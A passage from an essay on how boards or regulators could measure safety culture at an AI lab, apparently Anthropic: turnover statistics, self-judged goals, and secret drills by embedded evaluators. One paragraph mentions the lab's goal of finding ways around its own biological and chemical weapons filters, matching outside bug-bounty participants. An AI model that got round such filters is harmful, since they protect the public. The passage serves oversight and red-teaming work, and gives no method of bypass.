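Some distortions would have harmless causes. When Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety work, the length of service on those teams must have changed for reasons unrelated to turnover. Figures for small teams are also noisy. If 10% of a company's staff quit each year, a safety team of 30 would lose three people on average, but it would lose six or more by chance about one year in fourteen. A board should look at several years together before concluding that the team is in trouble.

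Published goals have a different weakness, which is that the company that sets them can also judge whether it has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. The company had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, and reported success in October. The goal doesn't sound easy, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and judged the result. Williams and Freund complain more generally that, under the new policy, the company is "grading its own homework." They also note that a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and that staff can report possible violations anonymously. A regulator could ask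 how many reports came in and what happened to them, though a low number might mean that little went wrong or that people were afraid to report it.

The best measures would observe conduct directly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. With the board's permission, these evaluators could run drills. Three days before a launch, they would plant a harmless but odd test result that no procedure covers, and see whether the engineer who finds it tells anyone. Twenty such drills would be enough to distinguish a lab where engineers report 80% of odd results from one where they report half, with less than a 10% chance of mistaking either lab for the other.

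The evaluators could then compare engineers by length of service, which would take more drills. If recent recruits reported as often as veterans, the lab would be either hiring careful people or teaching recruits to be careful. If only the veterans reported, its caution would depend on people who will eventually leave. The lab could cheat by warning its staff, so the evaluators would have to keep the dates secret even from most managers. After the first few drills, the lab would probably write a rule about odd results. That would be an improvement, but the evaluators would then have to test something else the rules don't cover.
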